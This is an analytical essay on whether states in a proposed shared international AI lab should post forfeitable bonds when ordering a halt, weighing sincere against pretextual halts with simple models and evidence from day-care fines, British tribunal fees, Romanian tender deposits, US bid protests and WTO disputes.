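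Two of their concerns also apply to a shared lab. First, AI might make the members so much richer that a sum that seems large today becomes trivial. This would be a bigger problem for a bond fixed in dollars than for one tied to the lab's daily costs. Second, a government's intentions can change, especially after an election. A bond partly avoids this because the government that orders the halt also puts up the money. During a long halt, though, a new government could inherit a deposit for a decision it disagreed with, and might lift the halt early or prolong it to save the money.

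Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reassurance when rivals are unsure of American intentions, because it then only has to reduce the rivals' fear enough to prevent a war. Similarly, a bond only has to give the other members enough confidence to look at the evidence before they try to restart the machines, rather than proof of honesty on the first day.

### How a bond could separate honest halts from dishonest ones

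Whether a bond can provide that confidence depends on four quantities: the halt's value to the member after subtracting its ordinary share of the idle-compute cost (V), the chance that the review body upholds the halt (q), the size of the bond (B), and how much one more dollar matters to the member, or its marginal value of money (λ). The member has a 1 − q chance of losing the bond. An ordinary member has a λ of 1, and a poorer member has a higher one.

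The expected pain of losing the bond is the chance of losing it, multiplied by its size and by how much each dollar matters. The member halts the lab if the halt is worth more than that:

V > (1 − q)λB

Suppose a sincere member values the halt at 100 and has a 60 percent chance of winning the review. With a bond of B, its expected loss is 0.4B, so it will halt if the bond is below 250. A pretextual member values the delay at 60 and has a 10 percent chance of winning. Its expected loss is 0.9B, so it will halt if the bond is below about 67. Any bond between 67 and 250 lets the sincere member act and stops the pretextual one. If the other members know this, they can take the halt as good evidence of sincerity.

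Differences in wealth can make this impossible.

| Member | V | q | λ | Halts if the bond is below |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sincere, average wealth | 100 | 0.6 | 1 | 250 |
| Pretextual, average wealth | 60 | 0.1 | 1 | 67 |
| Sincere, poor | 100 | 0.6 | 5 | 50 |
| Pretextual, rich | 60 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 133 |

The poor member is as worried as the first member and as likely to be right, but it will not halt the lab if the bond is above 50. At 50, both pretextual members would still halt it. A bond above 133 stops them both but also stops the poor member, so no single amount stops only the pretextual members.

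With these values of V and q, one bond can separate a sincere member from a pretextual one only if a dollar matters less than 3.75 times as much to the sincere member as to the pretextual one. That is a narrow margin. If the value of a dollar were inversely proportional to a government's budget, a dollar would matter 100 times as much to a state that spends USD 5 billion a year as to one that spends USD 500 billion. Forethought's nine founders are all wealthy countries, though their budgets differ a lot. The problem would become much more serious if poor states joined, and the obvious response is to scale each member's bond to its means.

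In practice nobody will know V or q exactly, so a bond will deter some members of each type. Suppose 30 percent of the halts that members are considering are pretextual, and the bond deters four fifths of the pretextual halts but none of the sincere ones. Only about 8 percent of the halts that go ahead are pretextual. If the bond also deters half of the sincere halts, the figure rises to about 15 percent. So a bond that is too high for honest members deprives the lab of their warnings and makes the remaining warnings less believable.

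The treaty could instead let each member choose its deposit, so that a member could show more confidence by risking more. In the example, a sincere member of average wealth with a 90 percent chance of winning would risk up to 1,000. A poor member with the same chance could risk only 200 at most, so the others might mistake its poverty for doubt. Quek attributes to Fearon a related conjecture that a small, half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. A fixed formula would at least prevent the others from reading anything into a small deposit.

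### When the bond misleads

Part of the separation comes from the review body's accuracy. In the example, it rejects 90 percent of pretextual halts and 40 percent of sincere ones. If both members valued the halt at 100, any bond between 111 and 250 would still deter only the pretextual halt. But if the body decided every case by tossing a coin, both members would halt with any bond below 200, and no one could tell from the bond which one was honest.

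A test that rejects nearly every halt is almost as bad as a coin toss at telling sincere members from dishonest ones. Under the unfounded standard in the twenty-halt example, a sincere member would lose its bond 95 percent of the time and a dishonest one 99 percent, so the bond would cost both about the same.

A bond would be especially useful as a sign that a member is serious when the member has secret evidence, such as a spy's report, that it can't show the other members. But it may not be able to show the review body either. If that reduced its chance of winning from 60 to 20 percent, the highest bond it would accept would fall from 250 to 125. A bond works better as a signal if the review body can examine secret evidence in private.

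The value of the halt to each member matters as much as the accuracy of the review. With the original chances, no bond works if the halt is worth 100 to the sincere member and 225 or more to the pretextual one. Patell and Guest object to sunk costs for the same reason, that the dishonest party may have more to gain.

The dollar example for injunction bonds suggests that this could easily happen. In that example, the sincere member, with a 10 percent chance of being right, would accept a bond of up to about USD 30 million. The pretextual member would gain about USD 87 million after paying its ordinary share of the cost, so it would accept a bond of almost that much even if it were certain to lose.

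A bond of USD 50 million would therefore deter the honest member from calling a halt, but not the dishonest one. The other members would then be wrong to treat the deposit as a sign of good faith, because only a dishonest member would pay it. If the honest member also counted the safety of its citizens and valued the halt at more than about USD 78 million, some bond amounts would again deter only the dishonest member.

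### Who keeps a forfeited bond

The chance of winning the review also depends on whether the people who judge the halt profit from rejecting it. Suppose a member with a 2 percent stake forfeits USD 50 million, and the lab divides the money among the other owners by stake. Under Forethought's shares, the United States would hold about 78 percent of the remaining founder votes before any outside investors buy in. If all the equity has owners, which is a fairer assumption because the proposal allows outside investors, the United States would receive about USD 26.5 million and a typical small founder about USD 1 million. The result is much the same if the lab uses the bond to offset the cost of its idle chips, because each owner bears less of the loss.

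Members that would receive forfeited money have a financial reason to reject the halt if they also vote on it. The sums are too small to matter much to a large government. For a state with an annual budget of USD 7 trillion, USD 26.5 million is about two minutes of spending. Full liability would create a stronger incentive, because rejecting a 30-day halt would save the United States its 52 percent share of the USD 660 million bill, or about USD 343 million. Members that stood to receive forfeited money would also have a reason to argue for larger bonds when they negotiated the treaty.

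Even a suspicion of bias could weaken the signal. If members expected the body to uphold only 20 percent of sincere halts and no pretextual ones, the limits in the first example would fall from 250 to 125 and from 67 to 60. A bond of 150 would previously have deterred only the pretextual member, but it would now deter both. The honest member would not act, however sure it was about the danger, because it doubted the judges.

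An independent panel would help, as long as the members that stood to gain did not appoint or pay its judges. The treaty could also send forfeited bonds to a recipient outside the lab, such as a fund for safety research. The members would then lose the same amount whatever the verdict, so they would have no financial reason to prefer one.

This second solution may make the bond a weaker deterrent. Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach (2020), in *Fines versus Damages*, ran experiments in which people could spend money to prevent accidents. People took less care when the payment after an accident was a fine that went to a good cause than when it was compensation of the same size. One plausible reason is that people mind losing money less if it will do some good. Governments may not feel this way, but a minister who had lost a bond could still tell voters that the money was going to AI safety.

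Forethought's plan offers a possible compromise, because it lets companies own shares in the lab but not vote. The treaty could use forfeited bonds to cover part of those companies' losses from the halt, so no voting member would receive the money directly. A government might still favor its own companies, so the lab would also need an independent panel.

### Buying a halt

A rich member may treat a bond as a price. In the model, it halts the lab if it expects to gain more than the halt is likely to cost. A study of day-care centers suggests that a charge may also weaken people's other reasons for holding back.

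Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centers closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay when parents came late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six randomly chosen centers then announced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under USD 3, for each child whose parents were at least 10 minutes late. The other four had no fine. After twelve weeks, the six centers dropped the fine without explanation.

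| Average late arrivals per center each week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–8 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Six centers with the fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without a fine | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals roughly doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. The first is that the contract did not cover lateness, so parents may have feared an unknown but serious consequence, such as losing their child's place. The small fine suggested that nothing worse would happen. The second is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favor and tried not to take advantage of it. Once it had a price, they felt free to buy as much as they liked.

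The fine was also small, at less than 1 percent of the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and parents rarely came more than half an hour late, so they were paying about what a babysitter would have charged. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the data. In criticism that Econlib quoted in 2005, he wrote that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records, and that he had been unable to speak to the teachers. He also found it hard to believe that the experiment had gone as described, because in his experience Israel seldom enforces its rules.

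Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the design at ten centers over 18 weeks. They also recorded each family's lateness, and the managers agreed to take calls from Rubinstein. Lateness rose again at the six centers with a fine, and rose further after the fine ended. The increase was larger among families that had often been late before. The second study addresses some of the criticism, but it is not an independent check because the same two researchers ran it.

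Later evidence is less favorable. In online surveys that described a similar fine, respondents said they would be late less often, and they returned to their original answers once the fine ended. What people say in a survey may differ from what they do when stuck at work, but the results are a good reason not to assume that every charge backfires.

Both explanations could apply to a halt. Without a charge, a government considering a halt on a pretext would have to worry about how the other states might respond, perhaps by cutting its access to the lab's models or refusing to cooperate on trade. If the treaty made the loss of a bond the only consequence, this uncertainty would disappear. The government could also claim that it had paid for the delay and owed nobody an apology. A bond of USD 50 million is less than four minutes of spending for a state with an annual budget of USD 7 trillion.

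The day-care centers that Gneezy and Rustichini studied introduced a fine for late pickups partway through the year, which changed what parents thought they knew about the rules. A shared lab could include the bond for halts in its treaty from the start. Gneezy and Rustichini report that many American day-care centers announce large late fees at the beginning of the year and seem to have few late parents, though they had not studied these centers systematically.

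The other difference is that nobody wants parents to be late, while a lab wants its members to order some halts. A small founding state may be sincerely worried but afraid of angering the United States. A clear price could make it less hesitant, because it would know what a mistake would cost and could say that it had followed the rules. So the change in attitude that made the Haifa fine backfire might help honest members, even as it encouraged dishonest ones.

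A very small bond is still risky. In another experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini paid people 60 shekels to take an intelligence test and offered some of them extra money for each correct answer. Those offered a tenth of a shekel per answer did worse than those offered nothing extra. Quek's respondents, however, found a threat more believable when it carried even a low refundable cost. A token bond could therefore make a halt look more sincere to the other members while making a dishonest member feel freer to order one.

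A bond large enough for a rich state to take seriously would be out of reach for a poor one. The treaty could instead add a penalty beyond the lost bond when the review body finds abuse. A member that halted the lab on a pretext might also lose its right to order another halt for some time. A rich state could not simply pay to avoid that penalty, and the penalty would cost a poor state no more money than a rich one.

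## Whether costs deter weak claims or poor claimants

No state has ever had to pay for halting a shared AI lab, so no one has tested whether a bond would deter pretextual halts without deterring sincere ones. But governments have raised the cost of bringing a legal claim several times, and records from before and after those increases give some idea of who stops bringing claims.

A charge screens by merit if it deters people with weak claims because they expect to lose, and by means if it deters people who cannot afford it, however good their claims are. A shared lab would want its charge to screen by merit. If it screened by means, the lab would miss warnings from poorer members, while richer members could still halt it on a pretext.

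A fall in the number of claims is not enough to show whether a charge has deterred weak claims or poor claimants. Suppose people bring 1,000 claims, half of them strong, with an 80 percent chance of success, and half weak, with a 20 percent chance. About 50 percent succeed. A charge then cuts the number of claims to 600. If the 400 lost claims are all weak, the success rate rises to 70 percent. If they come from poor claimants and are evenly split between strong and weak, it stays at 50 percent.

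| Evidence | Screening by merit | Screening by means |
|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | Falls | Falls |
| Share that succeed | Rises | Stays about the same, if poor people's claims are as good as other people's |
| Who stops claiming | People with weak claims, rich or poor | People with little money, whether their claims are weak or strong |

A flat charge also deters strong claims that are not worth much, since hardly anyone would pay 400 to recover 300. The success rate is an imperfect measure of the strength of claims, because many settle before a verdict and a charge can change which ones settle.

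### Fees in British employment tribunals

British workers can take disputes with their employers to an employment tribunal. This was free until July 2013, when the government introduced fees totaling GBP 390 for simple claims, such as unpaid wages, and GBP 1,200 for complex ones, such as unfair dismissal or discrimination. The government wanted users to bear part of the tribunals' cost, and hoped the fees would also encourage early settlement and discourage weak claims. A trade union challenged the fees, and the UK Supreme Court found them unlawful in *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), which contains much of the evidence about them.

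The number of claims that tribunals accepted fell by 66 to 70 percent and stayed low. The Ministry of Justice thought that an improving economy would have reduced claims by individuals by about 8 percent anyway, but it acknowledged that the fees had caused a sharp and lasting fall. It had expected a much smaller one. It had assumed that each GBP 100 of fee would reduce demand by 1 to 5 percent, which implies a fall of at most 20 percent for simple claims. Simple claims fell by more than complex ones, although their fee was only a third as large.

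The ministry compared individual claims from the nine months before the fees with later ones, and found that the success rate was consistently lower afterwards. Statistics for all claims moved in the same direction. If the missing claims had been mostly weak, the success rate should have risen. The government conceded that it had no basis for thinking that only stronger cases were going ahead.

Low-value claims fell the most. In the year before the fees, 34 percent of successful race discrimination claims led to awards below GBP 3,000. Three years later that share was 8 percent, and the median award had risen from GBP 4,831 to GBP 13,760.

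This is surprising at first, because tribunals normally ordered the employer to repay the fee if the worker won. The fee should therefore have worked like a bond and cost people with strong claims less. But many employers did not pay. According to the UK Supreme Court, only about half of the workers who won an award received all of it, and about a third received nothing.

A rough calculation can assume that a worker who wins has a 50 percent chance of receiving both the award and the refund, and that there are no other costs. With a fee of GBP 390, a claim for GBP 500 is then worth bringing only if the chance of winning is above 88 percent. For a discrimination claim for GBP 13,760, with a fee of GBP 1,200, the threshold is 16 percent. The fee would therefore deter a worker with a good case for a week's wages but not one with a poor case for a large sum. This could lower the average quality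 of claims even if everybody could afford the fee, and it may be one reason why the success rate fell. If employers always paid, the threshold for the GBP 500 claim would drop to 44 percent.

There is also direct evidence that the fees kept out people who could not afford them. Acas, the public conciliation service, surveyed people who had failed to settle a dispute but had not gone to a tribunal. The most common reason they gave for not going was the fees, and more than two thirds of those who gave it said they could not afford them. From this and other data, the ministry estimated that about 8,000 of the 83,000 people who contacted Acas in 2014/15 did not bring a claim because they could not afford the fees. It suggested that some of them may have meant only that they would have had to spend less on other things. The court replied that a fee is not affordable if an ordinary household has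 to give up reasonable spending to pay it. One of the union's hypothetical claimants was a single mother who worked full-time as a university secretary. Even on the government's figures, she would have had to go without new clothes, outings and similar spending for three and a half months to bring a complex claim.

Fee waivers were supposed to prevent this. The government expected at least 77 percent of claimants to qualify for a full or partial waiver, but by 2016 only about 29 percent received one. In most cases, anyone with GBP 3,000 in savings, including a partner's savings, had to pay in full. A separate power to waive the fee in exceptional circumstances was used 31 times in a year when individuals brought 86,130 claims.

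The exact effect of the fees is uncertain because the British figures compare one period with another and include no group of tribunals that stayed free. The role of conciliation also changed. The share of disputes that reached Acas but never became tribunal claims rose from 22 to 78 percent in two years. That share includes people who gave up without settling, although the ministry took the rise as a sign that conciliation was working. Some employers also seem to have delayed negotiations to see whether the worker would pay the fee. Even so, nothing in the evidence suggests that the fees mainly removed weak claims.

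### Romania's good conduct guarantee

Romania tried something closer to a forfeitable bond. From June 30, 2014, a company that challenged a public tender had to deposit a "good conduct guarantee" of 1 percent of the contract's value, capped at EUR 25,000 or EUR 100,000 depending on the type of contract. At first, the public authority automatically kept the money if the company lost or withdrew its challenge.

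CNSC (2015), the national council that decides these complaints, published monthly figures for the year. They add up as follows.

| Complaints in 2014 | January–June | July–December | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| About the tender documents | 1,097 | 197 | −82% |
| About the result of the tender | 1,548 | 911 | −41% |
| All | 2,645 | 1,108 | −58% |

Complaints in the first half of 2014 were only 3 percent lower than a year earlier, while those in the second half were 63 percent lower. Tenders fell by just 5 percent over the year. Companies do not seem to have rushed to complain before the deadline, since the total for May and June was only slightly higher than in 2013. The council also mentions earlier reforms, such as official checks on tender documents before publication. Complaints had been falling since 2009, but these reforms can hardly explain a drop from 477 in June to 251 in July.

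A company that complains about the result may win the contract for itself, but one that gets an unfair condition removed from the tender documents also helps every other bidder and is the only one risking a deposit. This may be why complaints about the documents fell twice as fast. A member that halts a dangerous training run is in a similar position to the company that challenges the documents, because the other members share the benefit.

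CNSC offers another explanation. Companies that complained about a result had already put up a separate bid guarantee, and under an older rule they could lose part of it if the complaint failed. Those that complained about the documents had not yet put up anything, so the new deposit was a bigger change for them.

It is harder to tell from the figures whether the deposit deterred weak complaints. The council upheld 1,351 complaints and rejected 2,407 in 2014, but these totals mix complaints from before and after the deposit was introduced. The ten most frequent complainants filed 236 complaints in 2013 and 222 in 2014, a fall of only 6 percent, while complaints overall fell by 35 percent. Their success rate barely changed, from 54 to 56 percent. The deposit seems to have discouraged occasional complainants more than regular ones, but this evidence is weak because the ten companies were not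 the same in both years and half of 2014 came before the deposit.

Fewer complaints did not mean fewer unlawful tenders. Romania Insider's *Romania's Complaints Council cancels public tenders worth EUR 846 mln* (2015) reports that the value of canceled tenders rose by 47 percent in 2014, though a few large contracts could account for that. The council thought the deposit had probably made companies more cautious, but warned that this did not guarantee that authorities were running tenders correctly.

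In January 2015, Romania's Constitutional Court struck down the provisions on automatic forfeiture. Companies still had to make the deposit, but now got it back whether they won or lost. When the European Court of Justice ruled on the scheme in September 2016, it therefore only had to decide whether a deposit that was always refunded was lawful. According to Sanchez-Graells, in *ECJ deviates from AG Sharpston's Opinion*, the court held that such a deposit was lawful. The judges considered 1 percent of a contract's value modest, particularly as companies could use a bank guarantee instead of cash. They also thought that having to find the money, or use up credit to get a guarantee, would make companies think harder about whether they had a good case.

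A deposit that always comes back costs a company only the interest or the bank's fee. If a company borrows EUR 100,000 for three months at 8 percent a year, it pays EUR 2,000, however strong its complaint is. The deposit can therefore screen out weak complaints only by making people stop and think. A company that cannot borrow, though, may be unable to complain at all.

Eleanor Sharpston, an advocate general who advised the court, had made much the same objection. She thought the deposit might not deter a company that wanted to harm a competitor, but might stop one with an arguable case and little money. Sanchez-Graells agreed with her in *AG Sharpston rightly opposes use of financial guarantees*. He later argued that the court could not expect a fair deposit to deter a rich company, because it would be too small. He would prefer fines for companies that abuse the system, with a deposit only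 where a court needs to make sure the fine is paid.

### US bid protests

The US bid protest is a closer parallel to a halt, because the complaint itself can stop the work. A company that loses a federal contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an agency that works for Congress. If it files in time, the government generally cannot award the contract, or let the winner start, until GAO decides. GAO (2025) says it must decide nearly all protests within 100 days. Until then, the contracting agency can go ahead only if it finds in writing that the matter is urgent or, once the contract is awarded, that going ahead is in the country's best interests.

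Congress has repeatedly considered making companies pay when they lose protests over federal contracts. According to Inside Government Contracts' *NDAA Increases Threshold for Task Order Protests and Directs Another Study* (2024), the idea goes back at least to the annual defense act for 2018, which provided for a pilot program, and the House included another in its bill for 2024. The original pilot would have charged companies for protests that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) denied, but the Department of Defense told the GAO that it had collected no costs under the program. Congress repealed the program in the defense act for 2021 because of the lack of data, according to Taft's *FY25 NDAA Could Lead to Costly Impacts for Bid Protests*.

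In the defense act for 2025, Congress revived the idea by asking the GAO to propose a way for losing protesters to pay the government's costs and the profits the winning company lost while the contract was on hold. SmallGovCon's *Making Unsuccessful Protesters Pay, Enhanced Pleading Standards* notes that the new wording seems to cover businesses of all sizes, so the earlier pilot was apparently narrower.

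In its reply in July 2025, the GAO declined to endorse such a rule. It could not work out a typical charge, because the Department of Defense does not record what protests cost it and seven trade and professional groups gave the GAO too little information to estimate lost profits. The GAO warned that charges could discourage companies from protesting or even from bidding, which would reduce competition and raise prices. Small businesses, which bring most of the protests, might suffer most. Because the loss varies so much from contract to contract, the GAO would also have to hear a second dispute about money after each protest.

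These are reasonable predictions, but nobody has tested them. The GAO described two options in case Congress wanted to go ahead anyway. Under the first, the department could withhold profit from an incumbent contractor whose protest was dismissed as legally or factually insufficient, or for breaking procedural rules. Incumbents may have a particular reason to protest, since they can sometimes keep working while the new contract is on hold. Under the second, any company whose protest was dismissed on these grounds would pay the department's costs and the winner's lost profits. A company that lost a serious case after a full review would pay nothing under either option. The department thought the costs of the first option would outweigh its benefits.

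Protests fell by 32 percent over ten years without a loser-pays rule, and those about defense contracts fell by 48 percent. The law firm Pillsbury says contractors cited this decline in arguing against the 2025 proposal. GAO suggests three possible causes: the Department of Defense began giving losing bidders fuller explanations of its decisions, Congress raised the value above which companies can protest certain defense orders, and GAO introduced a filing fee, which was USD 350 in 2018 and is now USD 500.

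The fee applies to all protests, while the other two changes concern defense. Between 2018 and 2024, defense cases fell by 40 percent and other cases by 22 percent. That suggests that the changes specific to defense caused a good part of the decline in defense cases, though other differences between agencies could also be responsible. A fee of a few hundred dollars would probably not stop a company that had lost a contract worth millions. If the fuller explanations reduced protests, it was probably because some companies had been protesting mainly to find out why they lost. That is another reason to let members question the lab before they order a halt.

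### Paying in every case or only after losing

In theory, a charge that only losers pay should be better than a universal fee at deterring weak claims without deterring strong ones. Suppose a tribunal can charge every claimant 10, or charge only the losers 20. A claimant with an 80 percent chance of winning pays 10 under the first rule and an average of 4 under the second. A claimant with a 20 percent chance pays 10 under the first and an average of 16 under the second. If there are equal numbers of both, the tribunal collects the same amount on average under either rule, but claimants with strong cases fare much better when only losers pay.

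A charge on losers can also be worse for poor people than a fee. Someone with savings of 15 can pay a fee of 10 but cannot cover a charge of 20 for losing, even if losing is unlikely. The charge may therefore screen out weak claims better than the fee while also deterring more poor claimants. If the tribunal doesn't take a deposit, a claimant with no money might go ahead anyway because there is nothing to collect, but a cautious claimant with a house or some savings might not.

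Between 1980 and 1985, Florida applied the English rule to medical malpractice suits, which made the losing side pay the winner's legal fees up to a reasonable limit. Under the American rule, each side pays its own lawyers whatever the result.

Suppose that a successful claim is worth 100 and each side spends 20 on lawyers. A patient with a 90 percent chance of winning expects to gain 70 under the American rule and 86 under the English rule. A patient with a 25 percent chance expects to gain 5 under the American rule but lose 5 under the English rule. The English rule therefore encourages strong claims and discourages weak ones. A bond discourages weak claims but does not encourage strong ones, because a member whose halt is upheld only gets its own money back.

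In *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules*, Hughes and Snyder (1995) used the Florida data to study how the two rules affect settlements and trials. They separated the rules' effect on which cases reach the point of settling or going to trial from their effect on what the two sides do after that, because patients could win more often at trial either by bringing better claims or because the weaker ones settled first. This distinction concerns only the merit of claims. Learning whether poor patients with good claims were also deterred would require data on the incomes of those who never sued.

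The view that charges on losers screen claims better rests more on arithmetic than on evidence. The British fees are a good reason to distrust upfront charges that may not be refunded. But they do not prove that a reliable refund would have raised the success rate, since some workers still could not have afforded the fee. In Romania, automatic forfeiture coincided with a very large fall in complaints, but it is unclear how many of the lost complaints were weak. For a halt bond, the safest lesson is that a refund helps sincere members only if it is prompt and certain. The lab could ensure this by keeping the money in a separate account, so that it never had to ask members to pay it back.

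### From litigants to states

The most important difference between a litigant and a member of a shared lab is who benefits from their action. A worker who claims unpaid wages mostly wants the money, while a justified halt protects every member and people outside the lab. Even for ordinary employment claims, the UK Supreme Court saw the government's failure to consider wider benefits to society as a fundamental mistake. The government's assessment had assumed that tribunals benefited only the people who used them. Ignoring wider benefits would be a far more serious mistake when setting a charge for halts.

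Money probably affects governments differently too. A worker pays the fee personally, often just after losing a job, while a minister who orders a halt spends public money and may worry more about being blamed if the halt is rejected than about the bond. Governments could therefore be less sensitive to the charge than the British figures suggest, or more sensitive if losing the bond became a scandal at home.

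But such pressures can affect public bodies too. The UNISON judgment discusses a 2008 case about the fees that English local authorities had to pay to bring certain family cases, including applications to take a child into care. The judges in that case asked whether there was a real risk that higher fees would deter authorities from making applications they ought to make, rather than assuming that a public body would always do its duty regardless of the fee.

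Success rates also measure merit less well for halts than for tribunal claims. A tribunal decides whether an employer broke the law, and a worker who loses usually had the weaker case. Under the unfounded standard, the honest member in the twenty-halt example would lose 19 reviews out of 20. A low success rate would therefore be weak evidence that halts lacked merit, and a rising one might mean that members had started to wait until the danger was almost certain.

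Finally, the British and Romanian figures cover thousands of claims, but a shared lab with nine founders might see only a handful of halts in a decade. If the review body upheld four halts out of ten before a change in the bond and six out of ten after it, the difference could easily be due to chance. It would make more sense to copy the Acas survey and ask members, in confidence, about halts they had considered but decided against. Their answers might not be fully frank, but a member saying it had been worried and could not raise the bond would be better evidence that the bond screens out poorer members than any count of actual halts.

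## Poorer members and real safety concerns

A charge for rejected halts might stop a poor member from acting on a real danger, because it cannot afford to pay if its halt is rejected. This argument has four premises: poorer members may know something that the others don't, each dollar matters more to them, they have fewer experts to defend a halt before the review body, and they receive only a small part of the safety that a justified halt provides. Only some of these premises have much to do with poverty.

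The nine founding states in Forethought's proposal are all wealthy, so the problem would become serious only if the lab let poorer states join with the same power to halt it.

### Testing the silencing argument

The harm from one member's silence depends on what the others can see. In the earlier example, nine founders each had a 50 percent chance of recognizing a real danger, and the chance that all nine missed it was about 0.2 percent. If one founder can no longer afford to act, the chance that nobody acts rises only to 0.4 percent. If a charge stops all eight small founders, so that only the United States would act, that chance rises to 50 percent. One member's silence also matters much more if it saw something that nobody else could.

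A poorer member seems more likely to have a real safety concern about deployment than about training. Evidence about a training run is mostly in the lab's own records, where a poor member with few experts is less likely than others to spot a problem. Once the lab releases a model, a poor country may be the first to see it fail in a local language or help an armed group that no other member is watching. It might also learn of a problem because it hosts a data center or has citizens on the lab's staff.

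A poor member that can't afford to halt the lab could take its evidence to a richer one. But the richer member would have to believe the evidence and want the work to stop.

The premise about money is true almost by definition. The 30-day bill of USD 660 million would take 13 percent of a low-income member's annual budget. How much this matters depends on the size of the charge and whether the treaty adjusts it to what a member can afford.

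The shortage of experts is also partly a money problem, since a member can hire lawyers and engineers. In the earlier example, a halt cost 10 units and had a 5 percent chance of averting a harm of 1,000. A member with a 2 percent stake expected a net gain of 0.8 units if all members shared the loss. If the 10 units stand for the USD 660 million bill, that gain is worth about USD 53 million, so spending USD 5 million to prepare the case would not change the member's decision. If the chance of danger were only 1.2 percent, the expected gain would fall to about USD 2.6 million and the member would not seek a halt. Fees would therefore deter only halts whose expected benefit barely exceeds their cost. Time is a bigger difficulty, because a ministry that employs nobody who understands AI training would have to find such people within days.

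A member gets a small share of the benefit of a halt because its stake is small, not because it is poor. A rich country with a 2 percent stake has as much reason as a poor one to leave a costly halt to somebody else. A poor country with a large population may have more reason to act than its stake suggests, because so many of the people at risk are its own citizens.

So the silencing argument combines two problems, small stakes and small budgets, and a treaty could solve the budget problem without solving the stakes problem.

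### Why a small stake makes groundless halts cheap

The best argument for a charge also concerns members with small stakes. If a halt costs 10 and members share the loss by stake, a member with a 2 percent stake loses 0.2. A groundless halt is then worthwhile for that member if it brings a private gain above 0.2, even though the other members lose 9.8. In the 30-day example, a government with a 2 percent stake would bear about USD 13 million of the USD 660 million cost, so it could benefit from a halt that gained one of its own companies USD 14 million. The United States, with a 52 percent stake, would need to gain more than USD 343 million.

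When members share losses, a small member that pays 2 percent of the cost of a halt has the right incentives only if it halts the lab for safety, because it then also gets 2 percent of the benefit. If it halts the lab for private gain, it keeps all of the gain and still pays only 2 percent of the cost.

The member may not even have to use the switch. A halt would cost it 0.2 and the others 9.8, so it could threaten to halt the lab and ask for a payment of 1 not to. The threat is believable because carrying it out would cost the member so little, and paying would save the others 8.8 that month. But paying would also encourage more threats, and with eight small founders there could be many.

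This argument applies to any member with a small stake, and it doesn't assume that poor governments are less honest than rich ones. Poverty strengthens it only because a given sum, whether from a local company or a foreign government, is more tempting to a state that badly needs money.

### Halts by proxy

The private gain could come from another state. Suppose a rich country expects its companies to gain USD 100 million if the lab loses a month, but it has no right to halt the lab or doesn't want to be seen doing so. If members share the losses, it could pay a member with a 2 percent stake any amount between USD 13 million and USD 100 million to order the halt, and both would gain.

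A bond makes such a deal more expensive but may not prevent it. With a USD 50 million bond that counts toward the lab's loss, the halting member would lose about USD 62 million in total, and the two states could still both gain from a deal. The bond would have to be about USD 89 million to rule that out.

The bond would also deter a sincere poor member more than a sponsored one. The sincere member has to risk its own money, while a sponsored member's backer would pay the deposit and cover any loss. A bond of USD 50 million could therefore stop a poor member from acting on a real concern without stopping a sponsored one. Cutting the bond to USD 1 million to suit a poor member's budget would help the sincere member, but it would also reduce the sponsor's cost to about USD 14 million.

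States seem to pay for each other's votes. *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) cites research which found that a temporary seat on the United Nations Security Council creates room for vote-buying and brings preferential treatment from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. A temporary member has one vote in fifteen and no veto, so the power to stop the lab on its own would presumably be worth more. It would also be hard to connect a halt with a loan or trade concession made months later.

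But such a deal is risky for the sponsor, which could not enforce it in any court. Too many officials might know about the deal to keep it secret, and if it came out, the sponsor would have to answer to every other member of the lab.

### Reputation, retaliation and dependence

Even without a formal charge, a member that halted the lab on a pretext could face serious consequences. The other members would trust its next warning less. They might also cut aid, obstruct it in other negotiations or try to exclude it from the lab. Exclusion would especially harm a small state that had given up its own frontier training and relied on the lab for access to advanced models.

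These costs could easily exceed 0.2. Suppose the lab is worth 1,000 units to its members over its lifetime, so a member with a 2 percent stake would lose 20 if excluded. If the review body rejects 90 percent of pretextual halts, and each rejection carries a 25 percent chance of exclusion, a pretextual halt costs that member 4.5 on average, plus its share of the idle-compute cost. A private gain of 1 or 2 would no longer justify the halt.

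The same threat would also deter the sincere member from halting the lab. In the 5 percent example, no danger is found in 95 percent of its halts. If the others hold each of those against it, it expects to lose 4.75 through exclusion, against an expected gain of 0.8. Informal punishment is therefore also a charge on halting, but it has no upper limit and is never refunded. Anyone who relies on it to answer the small-stake argument has to accept that it also deters honest members, unless the others wait for the review and forgive reasonable mistakes.

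The diplomatic and reputational restraints on halting the lab also fall unevenly. A member with powerful allies can expect protection, while one that depends on the lab's largest owner for aid or defense has the most to fear. A reputation built over years may matter less to a leader who expects to leave office in months. These restraints probably make frivolous halts rare, but they do a poor job of deterring only the members that should be deterred.

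### Poor countries at the WTO

Trade disputes offer some evidence on why poor states don't use their rights. A member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can complain if another member breaks the trade rules, first through consultations between the two governments and then, if those fail, before a panel. A complainant that loses owes no damages. If poor states still don't complain, something other than a charge for losing must be deterring them.

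Bown and Hoekman (2005), in *WTO dispute settlement and the missing developing country cases*, report that the poorest WTO members almost never take part in disputes that affect their exports, either as complainants or as interested third parties, and attribute this to the cost of a long legal process. Nordström and Shaffer (2008), in *Access to justice in the World Trade Organization*, add that this cost is roughly the same however much trade is at stake. A country with small exports may therefore find that a good case isn't worth bringing.

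Poor countries export less and so have less to complain about, but this seems to explain only part of why they take part in fewer cases. Bown (2005) examined which countries joined a case, among those whose exports the disputed policy had affected between 1995 and 2000. The value of the exports mattered, but so did a country's legal capacity, its ability to retaliate and its political and economic relations with others.

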